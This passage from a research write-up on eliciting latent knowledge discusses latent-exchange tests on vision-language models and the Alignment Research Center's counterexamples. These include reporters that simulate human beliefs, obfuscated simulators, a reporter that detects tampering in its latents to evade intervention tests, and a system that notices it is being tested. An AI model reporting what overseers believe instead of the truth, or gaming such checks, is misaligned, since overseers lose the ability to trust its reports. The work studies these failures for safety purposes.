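The effect was much weaker in some other models. Gemma-4-12B improved from 34.0 to 37.6 per cent, so even when a probe can easily decode a fact, using that fact to change the model's answer may be hard. On real photographs of the same kind, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 75.0 to 80.6 per cent, while both Gemma models became slightly less accurate.

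Zou and Marttinen do not exchange latents between two episodes. The wrong answers are also not the human-simulator failure, because a person would usually see which object is closer from other depth cues, such as fog and a chequered floor. Zou and Marttinen also used correct answers to select the layer and strength of the intervention. They chose the settings by how much they improved the answers on a separate set of misleading scenes, which a team with a real vault could not do.

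### Reporters that could pass such tests

A reporter's answers can depend on the latents without being honest. In the Alignment Research Center's contest, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters that give different answers about worlds with the same footage. A human simulator could earn this reward by working out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then picking one using the latents as a random seed (the starting number from which a program generates random choices).

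Exchanging *u* could change such a reporter's answer, but the new answer would be correct only by chance. If a person would consider the two possibilities equally likely, the reporter would match the exchanged state half the time, and would match at least 18 of 20 independent exchanges with a probability of about 1 in 5,000. The team can make this comparison only because it knows the correct answers from the scene states. With a real vault, the team would see the answers change but wouldn't know whether the new ones were correct.

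Other entrants wanted to recognise a human simulator by how closely it resembles a model that predicts human behaviour, or by how easily training can turn it into one. The Center's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, which makes the same calculation in a form that is hard to understand or reuse. In cryptography, obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but reveals as little as possible about how it works. If a human simulator is much simpler than a direct translator, the obfuscated version may also be simpler than the translator.

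Obfuscation alone would not help the reporter pass a latent exchange, because the test depends on its answers, not on whether anyone can follow its computation. But a reporter could treat an intervention as a message. The Center describes one that checks a particular part of the latents for tampering. It normally simulates a person, but if it finds tampering, it treats the change as a hypothetical question, such as "What if the diamond were gone?", and answers as a person would under that assumption.

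This reporter is a particular problem for methods that search for the smallest change that alters the reporter's answer, because the search will find the part the reporter uses as a signal. The exchange test instead takes its replacement values from a real episode. These values still contradict the commands in *v*, so a reporter trained on exchanges could learn to recognise the contradiction. The team should therefore use the test only after training.

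There may also be no fixed set of latents to exchange. The Center imagines a predictor that keeps a list of statements about the world in its own internal language. Where it stores each statement could depend on the order in which it added them, so the diamond's position might be stored in different places in episodes A and B. Copying the same latents from one episode to the other would then produce nonsense.

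### Interpretations chosen to fit the labels

Even a reporter that translates the latents may give words the wrong meanings. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word of a language, and a sentence can be true under one interpretation and false under another. Training a reporter searches for an interpretation that connects words to latents and makes the teacher's answers true. If the teacher sometimes answers wrongly, the interpretation that best fits the teacher's answers as a whole may connect "diamond" to something other than the predictor's representation of diamonds.

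Suppose the predictor has 5,000 latents and the teacher has labelled 1,000 episodes "yes" or "no". Unless the latents depend on each other in some special way, a linear probe can fit any such labels perfectly, even labels chosen by coin toss. More labels and a penalty on complexity will remove accidental dictionaries like this one, but they may not remove a dictionary that connects "the diamond is safe" to the predictor's representation of what a guard will believe, because that dictionary also fits the guard's mistakes.

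In an extreme case, the reporter could first work out what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. The answers therefore have to be true under the intended interpretation, because requiring only that they be true under some interpretation rules out very little.

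The exchange test depends on a dictionary too. The team finds *u* with a probe chosen because its readings match the annotation program's answers. If the team trained the reporter on the same answers, the probe and the reporter may agree only because they fit the same labels. The test therefore also checks the predictor's forecast of what appears when the arm removes the picture. If changing *u* makes the predictor forecast an empty pedestal, then *u* affects the predictor as the diamond's position should. That result does not depend on any teacher's labels.

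A more ambitious remedy would be to train the reporter on the work of researchers who study what the parts of a network do. These researchers could follow each of the predictor's representations from when it first appears in training, instead of interpreting the finished predictor from scratch. The reporter would still learn any mistakes they made consistently, but training would encourage it to use the predictor's structure.

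### Studying faithfulness in current models

The random-seed and obfuscated reporters show what is possible in the worst case, but not what training usually produces. Researchers could learn more about the usual case by studying faithfulness in current models. Here, a report is faithful if the process that produces it depends on the right internal structure, whether or not the report is correct. The hope is that unfaithful reports in current models arise in much the same way as the failure people fear in more powerful ones.

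A model could consistently report the guard's mistaken belief, so consistency alone does not make its answers faithful. Researchers would need to find out whether the model also represents what really happened and what determines which of the two it reports.

Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters were right in 34.8, 42.8 and 45.0 per cent of the depth scenes in which the closer object was higher in the picture. Where the closer object looked smaller, accuracy fell with model size, from 54.8 to 50.2 to 34.6 per cent. The larger models were therefore not consistently better at using depth when the picture was misleading. Repeating the exchange test on models of different sizes, before and after they learn to answer questions, would show whether the same is true of hidden objects.

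This approach assumes that the causes of unfaithful reports stay similar as models improve. A more capable system might, for example, detect that it is being tested, which could cause a kind of failure that current models don't show.
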